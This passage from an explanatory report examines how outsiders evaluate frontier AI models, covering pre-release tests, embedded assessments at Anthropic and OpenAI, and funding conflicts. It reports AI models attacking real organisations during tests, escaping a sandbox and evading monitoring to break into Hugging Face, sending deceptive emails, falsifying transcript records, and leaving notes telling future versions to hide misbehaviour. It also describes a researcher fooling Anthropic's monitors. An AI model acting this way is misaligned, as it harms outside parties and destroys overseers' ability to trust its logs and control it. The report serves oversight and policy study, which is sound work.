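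On 28 September, UK AISI announced that Astra did this more often than previous OpenAI models. OpenAI had released Astra 25 days earlier, and the system card's summary of the institute's results didn't include that comparison. Both organisations may have measured correctly, since a model can avoid one kind of forbidden target and attack another. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's test would have overestimated how well Astra stayed within limits.

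The institute had reservations about its own result because Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it had recognized that nobody could get hurt, the test is much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. In this case, Astra's suspicion could have made it look more dangerous than it was.

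Outside evaluators can also examine a developer's reasoning without repeating its tests. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development. This doesn't mean that the risk was high. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report in line with changes they had already discussed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was more favorable, finding the evidence generally clear but calling for more analysis in places. Both reviews came after Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, the main model they covered, so they could improve the company's case but not delay the launch.

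### Government institutes as testers

A government institute has no model to sell and can use secret information about real attackers, which a private evaluator would struggle to get. UK AISI and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

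Anyone can download an open-weight model once it is public, so testers don't need the developer's help. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without their involvement. To test an unreleased closed model, even a government institute usually needs the developer's invitation, and UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. In 2024, UK AISI considered the science too immature for testers to certify that a model was safe.

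*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over a test's design from control of the computing power, funding and model access the test needs. In the 12 African evaluation projects it studied, evaluators who had authority only over design never achieved more than partial independence. There is a similar division among government institutes. In three joint exercises, the institutes that led the work also ran the models, while Kenya's contributed tasks and translations but had no documented role in running the models. UK AISI has far more money and computing power than most of the African projects, but a developer can still refuse it access to an unreleased model.

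### The developers' case for keeping control

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside tests should complement internal ones, not replace them. It says that internal teams know their systems best and that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely. It wants developers to decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and to give them only the information they need. Someone at one of the companies Stein-Perlman discussed reportedly said that external evaluators were "very slow" and worse at drawing out models' abilities.

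Sometimes it makes sense for the developer to run the tests itself. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it wanted to know how dangerous someone could make them through further training. Few outsiders had the equipment to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment and had outside experts review the method over several weeks. It changed the final procedure in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of their suggestions.

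An accident in July 2026 strengthened the case for tight security. According to OpenAI, UK AISI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards to measure its full ability and given it live internet access so it could download tools. The institute ran a similar test on Anthropic's Mythos 5. It later identified 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake GitHub accounts and sent deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

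A developer could reasonably hesitate to hand its next model to testers after that. But the accident is a reason for strict security wherever the tests take place, not for keeping them inside the company, because OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face the same month. Strict security can also make results harder to interpret, as it did in UK AISI's September test of Astra, which protected outsiders by having no access to any real network.

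Security is a much better reason to limit testers' access to a model than to limit their testing time. A developer that trusts a tester with a model for three days could usually trust it for three weeks under the same precautions. The main drawback of the extra time is a later launch, which the developer has a commercial interest in avoiding. Apollo proposes that outside testers get the same access internal testers had, unless the developer can show that they don't need it, and suggests isolated facilities for the most sensitive work.

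### The limits of a test before release

In the hypothetical hacking case, an outside team that spent three days repeating the company's one-week test would probably get about 38% again. This would confirm that nobody falsified the result and make the launch look safer, but the score would still be too low. A team with its own methods and enough time might find the 55%.

Outside testing therefore removes part of the conflict, because it makes it harder for the developer to misread or misreport a result unnoticed. But the developer still decides who tests the model, for how long and what happens next. OpenAI released Astra the same day it published UK AISI's findings. This may have been reasonable, since the company had other evidence and had added monitoring, but the institute had no power to delay the release.

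These tests can also come too late, because a company may already be using the model internally. OpenAI's staff were using Astra as a coding agent before its release. The company didn't mention any role for outsiders in its new checks before internal use. UK AISI has begun to test the monitoring systems that companies use internally, which gives outsiders some view of the period before release.

METR had to rely on OpenAI's account of incidents involving GPT-5.6 Sol inside the company. It found the incidents oddly reassuring, because they suggested that OpenAI's monitoring was catching bad behaviour and that the model wasn't hiding it well. If a later model had fewer incidents, it might be better behaved or better at avoiding detection. METR believed evaluators could not tell which from an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

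## Outside evaluators working inside the company

If the outside team in the hacking example could work in the developer's offices for a few months, it would still run its own tests, but it could also read the plan that gave the company's testers one week. It could ask the testers why they stopped at 38%, and perhaps find a message in which one of them guessed that better tools would push the score past 50%. A team with access only to the model would see none of this, and the system card probably wouldn't mention it.

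Charnock, Williams and colleagues make the most detailed case for this arrangement in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They want outside evaluators to have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who work on making models pursue what people intend. Evaluators could in theory work remotely, but Charnock and colleagues prefer on-site work because staff are close by and the company doesn't have to open its most sensitive systems to an outside network.

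### What evaluators can learn on site

A developer can make a test easier to pass by training the model on very similar exercises. A good score on a test of whether the model resists being shut down would then be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has argued that outsiders can detect this only if they see the training data, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

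Evaluators on site can also find out what staff believed. Two testers may stop testing after a week and write identical reports, one because she thinks the score has levelled off and the other because she is afraid to ask for more time. Only the second has given way to product pressure, and nobody could tell that from her report, though interviews, meetings and internal messages might reveal it. Charnock and colleagues point out that employees may tell a visiting reviewer things in conversation that they haven't raised with management.

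Outside evaluators working inside a company can also check whether it followed its own rules. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, testers are supposed to use a model's strongest settings, and evaluators could check the logs to see whether they did. A remote evaluator could ask for the logs but might not know which ones exist or notice if some were missing.

In the earlier formula, this access raises q for the company's own testers, because someone may trace a missed danger to them before the model harms anyone. It changes D much less, because the same manager still reviews the testers' performance. Staff who know that outsiders will read their messages may also move awkward conversations to the phone.

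### Three weeks at Anthropic

One outside researcher, David Rein of METR, carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. He spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring and security that Anthropic applies to its own AI agents, as METR (2026) reported in March 2026. Anthropic gave him substantial access to its systems, and its staff answered his questions and commented on his work.

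Rein found several vulnerabilities that were new to Anthropic. Some agent activity went unmonitored, and he could fool some of the monitors that did run. Anthropic fixed one fault within a day and later patched others. METR judged that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's Sabotage Risk Report on Claude Opus 4.6. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model within days or weeks, but not every attack.

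This is fairly good evidence for working on site. Rein thought an attacker could easily guess many of the weaknesses, but that many others were hard to spot without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic could have built a copy of those systems for a remote tester, but it would have had to keep the copy up to date, and the tester would have had to trust that it matched.

The exercise was also very limited. In the published findings, Rein doesn't say whether anyone at Anthropic reviewed the monitors' warnings in time to act on them. Product pressure seems most likely to affect this review, because ignoring a monitor is easy and halting a training run is expensive. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the human-review stage.

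METR later included Rein's findings in a broader study, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The participating developers gave METR their most capable internal models, along with private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR studied each company as a whole and designed the study to be repeated periodically, regardless of when models were released. An assessment on that schedule may come too late to stop a particular launch, but a launch date can't cut it short.

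### The Hugging Face attack and six days at OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The July attack began in a cybersecurity test, where OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in their sandbox, evaded the company's monitoring and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI has reported that less than 0.1% of its agents' traffic goes unmonitored. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the monitors that read models' reasoning weren't running on the tests involved. A coverage figure can be accurate and still leave out the activity that matters most. An evaluator inside the company could have asked which tests the figure covered.

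On 28 July, METR published a guide to how outsiders could investigate such incidents, covering the questions they should answer and the access they might need. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the attack on site. OpenAI first gave them two days, then invited them back twice, for six days in total.

The three evaluators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work to examine, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. Even if all three had spent six eight-hour days reading only the board, they would have had less than half a second for each entry. They therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they acknowledged in their report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The AI analysis cost roughly $400,000. Mother Jones reported that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the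 three, later wrote that the agents' output often left out key details or was wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

The investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The investigators couldn't question the model involved or directly inspect data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited, and asked how OpenAI had put its datasets together. Being on site made those exchanges easier, but the investigators still depended on what OpenAI supplied.

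Investigators could partly check the AI readers by sampling their judgements at random. If people reread 400 entries and found that the AI had misclassified 20, they could estimate an error rate of about 5%, give or take two percentage points. This works for common mistakes, but it would do little to reassure investigators that the AI hadn't missed the one message among 1.2 million that explains why the attack began.

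Six days was long enough to study how the agents behaved, the subject of the investigation. A separate inquiry would have to establish why staff let the tests continue after noticing suspicious activity in May and June, and whether they worried about delaying research. Rein's exercise at Anthropic didn't address that kind of question either. The two cases show that outsiders can work inside an AI company and find faults, but they provide almost no direct evidence about whether launch dates distort safety evaluations.

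TecnoAndroid reported that many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe outsiders stationed permanently at OpenAI might have prevented the attack. That is plausible, but OpenAI's own staff saw warning signs and didn't understand them, and an outsider might not have done any better, though an outsider would have had no research schedule to protect. Anthropic, which had already hosted Rein, later disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of three organisations through badly configured test environments. One person could not be expected to find every such fault in three weeks.

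### The September pledges and the November agreements

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged an ongoing arrangement for embedded evaluators, whom he considered key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. Altman matched the pledge on 12 September, offering "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea in general terms.

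The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are much more specific than Altman's pledge. thezvi quotes the company's description of all four agreements. Two of the evaluators give the fullest accounts of the terms: Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | Goodfire |
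|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unclear | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| Team size | Unclear | Six | Unclear | Unclear |
| Subject | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second study, of monitoring, awaits agreement | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
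| Systems | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to models and systems |
| Staff | Unclear | Those OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
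| Who approves the evaluators | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI | Unclear |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. METR will have considerable technical independence because it will set its own priorities within the run it studies, but the agreement limits it to that run. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but finding no problems there wouldn't show that OpenAI's other runs had none, and METR can't switch to a different run after hearing something worrying.

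Apollo will look at training, tests and use within OpenAI. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving notes that told future versions of itself to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. A tester who received only the final model might never see the notes, so Apollo has a good reason to start before the model is finished. Apollo has worked with OpenAI before, including on stress tests of training meant to prevent scheming. That experience should help it know where to look, but may make it harder for Apollo to question methods it helped to study.

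Transluce's assessment addresses the conflict between product and safety most directly, because it examines OpenAI's evaluations as well as its models. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning, use some of their own tools and ask for more access during the assessment. OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got.

The two organisations also plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. According to the passage thezvi quotes, it would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions. This is the part of the November plans most likely to show whether product pressure changes what OpenAI does with a bad result, but the details aren't final. Transluce wasn't due to start the first stage until December, and Apollo hadn't given a start date when it announced its pilot, so the agreements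 had produced little evidence by the end of November.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics' objections

OpenAI says it worked out the rules with input from the assessors, to balance deep access against security, confidentiality, oversight and the integrity of the assessments. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive tools and models, those that mattered most for checking important safety claims. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

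Inspectors in other industries also work under limits. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank on site, its inspectors work to a scope set in advance, in a lockable room, with read-only access to the bank's systems. A country must approve each nuclear inspector the International Atomic Energy Agency sends there, partly because governments want to protect industrial secrets. OpenAI's wish to approve Transluce's staff is therefore not unusual, and it can check them for legitimate concerns such as security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. But OpenAI invited its inspectors and doesn't have to renew the invitation, whereas a bank can't send the European Central Bank away if it dislikes the questions.

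Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them, she said, could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio also reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list.

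That reply helps an evaluator who already knows whom to ask for, but it is less useful to an employee with a secret worry. She would have to let her employer know she wanted to talk, so her D in the formula stays high. She may also remember the dispute over the three employees OpenAI fired in October, who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation. Whether or not OpenAI treated them fairly, their case could make others more cautious.

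All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside assessors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. Since Altman had already promised employee-like access, Balesni asked his colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" He said in a statement, quoted by thezvi, that nobody had a good answer. The three have a dispute with their former employer. Mother Jones, which also criticised the agreements, belongs to an organisation that is suing OpenAI. But Transluce supports their main point by stating that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

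OpenAI's limits interfere much less with research on its models than with research on its decisions. METR could learn a great deal about a training run without reading any Slack messages, but an evaluator trying to find out whether a manager shortened a test to meet a launch date would want to read those messages and speak to people the manager hadn't chosen. thezvi makes a related objection, that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is a little too strong, since Transluce will examine the company's tests and METR may examine its monitoring. But nobody has been asked to compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises overall, which was the purpose Amodei gave for embedded evaluators.

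Even some critics think the agreements are worth having. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, called the METR work extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step towards something broader. TecnoAndroid credited OpenAI with apparently being the first to put the idea into practice. Rein had already spent weeks at Anthropic, but OpenAI's arrangement, with six people for four months, is far larger than any earlier visit.

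### Choosing what to examine and what to open

In their September paper, Charnock and colleagues set out the choices a developer and an evaluator must make before an assessment. For the scope, they recommend starting with three subjects, all concerning AI that the company uses internally. Evaluators would examine whether monitors cover agents' activity and whether anyone acts on the warnings. They would test the restrictions on what agents can access, in case the monitors fail. They would study whether the models behave deceptively or exploit shortcuts, at every stage from training onwards.

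The check on warnings is probably the most promising of these for studying the conflict between product and safety. An evaluator could take 50 serious warnings from the past three months and trace each one, noting who saw it, how long they took to respond and whether any work stopped. If staff responded within an hour in quiet months but took up to four days before a launch, that would be much stronger evidence of product pressure than a resignation letter. These numbers are invented, but a company with good logs could supply real ones quite easily.

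Another limitation is that the paper concentrates on systems, so an evaluator could follow it closely and never ask how the company chose its tests or set its testing deadlines. Charnock and colleagues do want embedded assessments to eventually cover other areas, including whether companies keep any promises to slow development.

Evaluators can gather information from a company's infrastructure, its people and its documents. Each source makes up for weaknesses in the others. A document may describe a rule that nobody follows, and an engineer may mistakenly believe that a monitor is running. Charnock and colleagues would let evaluators see anything they ask for unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is more restrictive, allowing the company to withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or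 would expose intellectual property. According to UA.News, OpenAI has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable, but Apollo may have trouble checking this because it can't see what OpenAI withheld.

In October, METR proposed a broader alignment assessment. It wanted to establish the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do, and to analyse incidents inside the company, such as the Hugging Face attack. Ideally, its researchers would have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the company's training code and simulation tools. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that its agreement with METR was narrower than this proposal.

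The difference affects what METR can conclude. With the access in its proposal, it could start from an incident, form a theory about its cause and look for that cause elsewhere in the company. Under the agreement, it can search one training run thoroughly but may have to stop if the evidence leads outside that run. OpenAI could answer that a narrowly defined study is more likely to be finished. The Hugging Face investigation gives that argument some support, because three people quickly had more material than they could read.

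### Choosing how long to stay and when to arrive

An assessment can last a fixed time, run until the evaluators have answered their questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed period is the easiest to plan, but a company can postpone an embarrassing decision until the evaluators leave. The period can also end just as they find something, which is why the extra four days at OpenAI were useful. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence because companies change their models and monitoring so often that findings soon go out of date. Until that is feasible, they suggest repeated visits of flexible length, with extra visits after serious incidents.

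Developers could choose when evaluators visit, or visits could follow a regular calendar, respond to events such as an incident, or come unannounced. A developer that chooses the dates can avoid the month before a launch, when product and safety duties are most likely to conflict. A regular calendar removes that choice but gives staff time to prepare. Unannounced visits are harder to prepare for, but they disrupt work and would be difficult to combine with the security checks that AI companies want. Keeping evaluators in the building continuously avoids most of the problem, since someone is always there when a deadline approaches.

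Hosting outside evaluators would also be expensive, because developers have to provide equipment, supervision and staff time, though OpenAI has found that the alternative can cost more. After the Hugging Face attack, it said it had slowed model development and "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". The burden may be heavier for evaluators. Few organisations can do this work, and those that send staff to work inside one company will have fewer available to test another company's model before release.

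Developers also worry about secrets, because an evaluator who sits in the office for months will overhear things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest company-managed devices, separate workspaces, and a cooling-off period before an evaluator can join a competitor. OpenAI's protocols provide for cooling-off periods too, along with disclosure of conflicts of interest. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who can often leave for a rival straight away.

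### When evaluators come to share the company's outlook

An evaluator who stays at a company long enough to understand it may also start to see things its way. She eats lunch with the engineers, learns why each shortcut seemed reasonable and knows how hard everyone is working. Even without bribes or threats, she may come to think of a risk as normal, as NASA's managers did with the foam that fell off the space shuttle's fuel tank.

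The closest precedent is in nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation rules. It also forbids plant staff from warning colleagues that an inspector is coming, unless the inspector asks them to. This is more or less the access Altman promised, except that the law guarantees it and the plant doesn't choose the inspector.

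Even so, inspectors missed serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the commission's inspectors had known about signs of leaks and corrosion but hadn't recognised their importance. The inspectors may have lacked the right expertise, but the commission had also inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it considered the owner a good performer.

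Bank supervisors have had similar trouble. Their examiners work full time at the largest American banks. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to investigate what its supervisors had got wrong before the financial crisis. He found that staff were too deferential to the banks and reluctant to challenge their own superiors. One employee told him they had seen examiners start to side with the bank within three weeks of starting the job. This is only one person's impression, but Rein's entire stay at Anthropic was also three weeks, so short visits may carry the same risk.

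The usual remedy is to rotate inspectors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally limits them to seven years at one plant. Some senior US bank examiners also have to wait a year before they can accept paid work from a bank they supervised, which makes it riskier to go easy on the bank in the hope of a job there. Evaluators at AI companies would probably need shorter tours, because reactors change slowly and the products OpenAI now sells didn't exist seven years ago.

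A drawback of rotation is that inspectors take their knowledge with them when they leave. If a newcomer needs three months to learn a developer's systems and stays for a year, she spends a quarter of her tour learning them. Her replacement has to start again, perhaps just before an incident in which experience would have helped.

Rotating evaluators between companies is harder in AI because the developers are direct competitors. A nuclear inspector can move to another plant the next month, but OpenAI wouldn't want someone who has just spent a year reading its training code to move to Anthropic's offices. Suppose an evaluation organization keeps six people at one company, on one-year tours followed by a one-year break from any competitor. It would need twelve people, with half of them doing other work at any time, which would be hard for a small nonprofit to manage.

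A less demanding version would keep part of the team in place and replace the rest every few months, so that the team always includes both people who know the systems and people who are new to them. The evaluator could also ask colleagues who have never visited the developer to read the draft report and question why the team accepted each explanation. To do this well, they would need access to the evidence. In the Anthropic case, only some of Rein's own colleagues at METR received his report, and the version they received was redacted.

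## Who pays and appoints the evaluator

Rotation can stop an evaluator from growing too close to a company, but the company still decides whether to invite the evaluator's firm back. An employee who asks for three more weeks of testing risks a bad review from her manager, while an outside firm that does so may lose a client or its access to the next model. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the auditor's worry to CNBC (2026) in October: "Is my business going to dry up?"

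An evaluator's fear of losing a contract can be large even when the fee is small. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year and normally has a 90% chance of renewing. Each renewal is then worth $20 million to the evaluator, because it brings that year's fee and a good chance of many more. If a blunt report cuts the chance of the next renewal to 60%, it costs the evaluator 30% of $20 million, or $6 million on average, which is three years' fees. The report would cost the evaluator nothing if somebody else chose evaluators and ignored their previous conclusions.

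Refusing payment solves only part of this problem, because an unpaid evaluator still needs access to the model. Companies give that access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side", one person told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). He thought this dependence also led to short testing windows and limited access. Kalkar and colleagues likewise argue that the developer controls the terms whether it pays for an evaluation or only agrees to one. A remedy therefore has to address who appoints the evaluator as well as who pays.

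### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such a remedy can work comes from factories in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. Since the 1990s, plants with a high potential to pollute have had to get a yearly environmental audit from an outside firm. The auditors measured pollution at the plant and sent the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme already had a form of rotation, since it limited how many years in a row an auditor could serve the same plant.

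In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new rules for two years. The other plants continued to choose and pay their auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent technical staff then repeated some of the measurements at a random sample of the plants, without the auditor knowing in advance which ones they would check. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat readings.

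Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in the smoke), but in repeat checks, 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just under the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80% less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and told the truth more often when the plant wasn't paying them, so the new rules hadn't simply attracted more honest people.

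The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the largest penalties if reported accurately because the regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

Because the plants subject to the new rules were chosen at random, other differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the results. It is harder to tell which rule mattered, because the plants got randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat checks together. The fixed fee was also higher than many plants had been paying, so some auditors may have become more accurate partly because they could afford to take the measurements. Gujarat later adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

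Unlike the volunteers in the laboratory experiments by Moore and colleagues, the auditors in Gujarat depended on the plants for their livelihoods. Changing who paid them and who chose them made a very large difference.

### What AI evaluation could copy

The fixed fee from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy. A fund could agree on a price for a four-week hacking evaluation and pay it regardless of the result. The price would have to be high enough to cover a good job, because an evaluator on a low fixed fee saves money by stopping early.

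Repeat checks would also catch some kinds of misreporting. Suppose an evaluator runs the hypothetical 100-task hacking test and falsely records ten successes as failures. If a second team reran 20 tasks chosen at random, those tasks would include at least one of the false entries about 90% of the time. The developer would have to keep an exact copy of the model and the test software, and the second team would need to try each task several times, because a model can fail at a task it completed on an earlier attempt.

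But this kind of check would find nothing wrong with an honest report of 38% after one week. No instrument can measure a model's full ability the way one can measure a chimney's emissions on a given day. To catch an evaluator who stopped early, the second team would need to test for the extra three weeks, which would cost much more than a second visit to a chimney.

The accuracy bonus might even do harm. If evaluators earned more for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to use the usual methods. A tester who found an unusual way to reach 55% would lose the bonus if the second team missed it. A fund could instead reward evaluators for finding dangers that others can reproduce, but that would give evaluators a reason to find danger everywhere.

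Random assignment suits AI less well than it suited Gujarat, which had plenty of auditors who all measured the same pollutants with similar equipment. AI has only a handful of serious evaluators, and their skills differ, so a lottery might assign experts on deceptive models to test knowledge of viruses. Evaluators would also see the secrets of developers that compete directly with each other. A lottery among the teams qualified in a given subject would be more sensible, though some subjects might have only two such teams.

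Gujarat also had a regulator with the power to punish. More honest reports about an AI model might have less effect if the developer could ignore them and launch the model anyway.

### What credit ratings add

Until about 1970, credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) sold their ratings to investors, who wanted to know whether a company would repay its debts. The agencies then began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and S&P in 1974, so for a few years the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

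Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared S&P's and Moody's bond ratings in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* When investors paid S&P, it rated bonds lower on average than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. The increase was largest where S&P stood to earn more from the issuer. The switch in payment is a good explanation, because a general change in the economy would presumably have affected Moody's ratings as well.

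Competition from a rating agency paid by investors can also improve the ratings of agencies paid by issuers. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, found that when Egan-Jones, which charged investors, began to cover a company that S&P already rated, S&P's ratings became more responsive to that company's credit risk. If the same thing happened in AI, a few independently funded evaluators could make those paid by developers more careful, at least when both tested the same model.

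More competition for issuers' fees seems to have made credit ratings less reliable. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, won more business, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. Having more evaluators to choose from might similarly get an AI developer better service without giving the public better reports.

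Having investors pay for ratings also causes problems. An investor who buys a rating can pass it to others who haven't paid, and large investors sometimes want generous ratings because rules restrict which bonds they may hold. With AI, the people who have the most to lose from a dangerous model are mostly not customers who would pay for an evaluation. Insurers and large businesses might pay to learn whether a model leaks data or ignores instructions, but few would pay to find out whether it helps a stranger make a weapon.

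### Where the money comes from now

| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it still needs from developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Access and free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Fees from the organisations it works for | Contracts and access |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic, for its embedded work there | Contract and access |
| UK AISI | British taxpayers | Access to unreleased models |

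METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money. It lists foundations, individuals, pooled charitable funds and UK AISI among its supporters, and earns a little from advising the European AI Office. It can't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. Its earlier position was less strict. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in a set of posts, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, that it was open to gifts from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

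METR, which had fewer than 50 full-time staff, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in donor commitments in six months, according to CNBC. Its contributions in all of 2024 totalled $13.6 million. The increase weakens the claim that nobody can evaluate AI without the developers' money, at least while donors remain interested. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) had called philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field, and one well-funded organisation doesn't disprove that.

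METR also accepts what it calls "significant free tokens". These can be worth a lot, as the bill for AI analysis in the Hugging Face investigation showed. A developer could withdraw free tokens more quietly than it could cancel a contract. The developer could remove most of that threat by promising a fixed amount of tokens for several years, whatever the evaluator published.

Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally asks for a fair market price, as established industries do, until other arrangements become practical. It refuses work if payment depends on the result, and it accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. A set price is better than a secret favour, and charging for the work lets an evaluator grow without a rich donor. But Apollo's rule on payment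 protects only the result of the current contract. The evaluator in the $2 million example was also paid in full whatever it found, but it still stood to lose the next contract.

Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's staff to work inside Anthropic, and Accenture also does other business with it. Anthropic said in its announcement that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and that, in the long term, the money should come from pooled or government sources. It said it was paying now because the work was urgent. That is a fair reason for a first contract, but it would become weaker if the arrangement were repeatedly renewed.

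Investors also finance evaluators. Vals AI, a for-profit company that tests how well models do industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will expect a return, and AI developers are obvious customers for a company that sells AI tests.

Developers have sometimes paid for a test without disclosing it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. The contract barred Epoch AI from revealing this until around the time OpenAI announced an impressive score on the test in December 2024. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement. Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open. Nobody showed that the score was false, but readers lacked information they needed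 to judge it.

Government institutes don't rely on fees or donors, but they depend on politicians. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and put more emphasis on American competitiveness in its mission. A government that wants its country's AI companies to beat foreign competitors has an interest in the success of their products, even if it owns no shares in them.

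### Shares, job moves and standard terms

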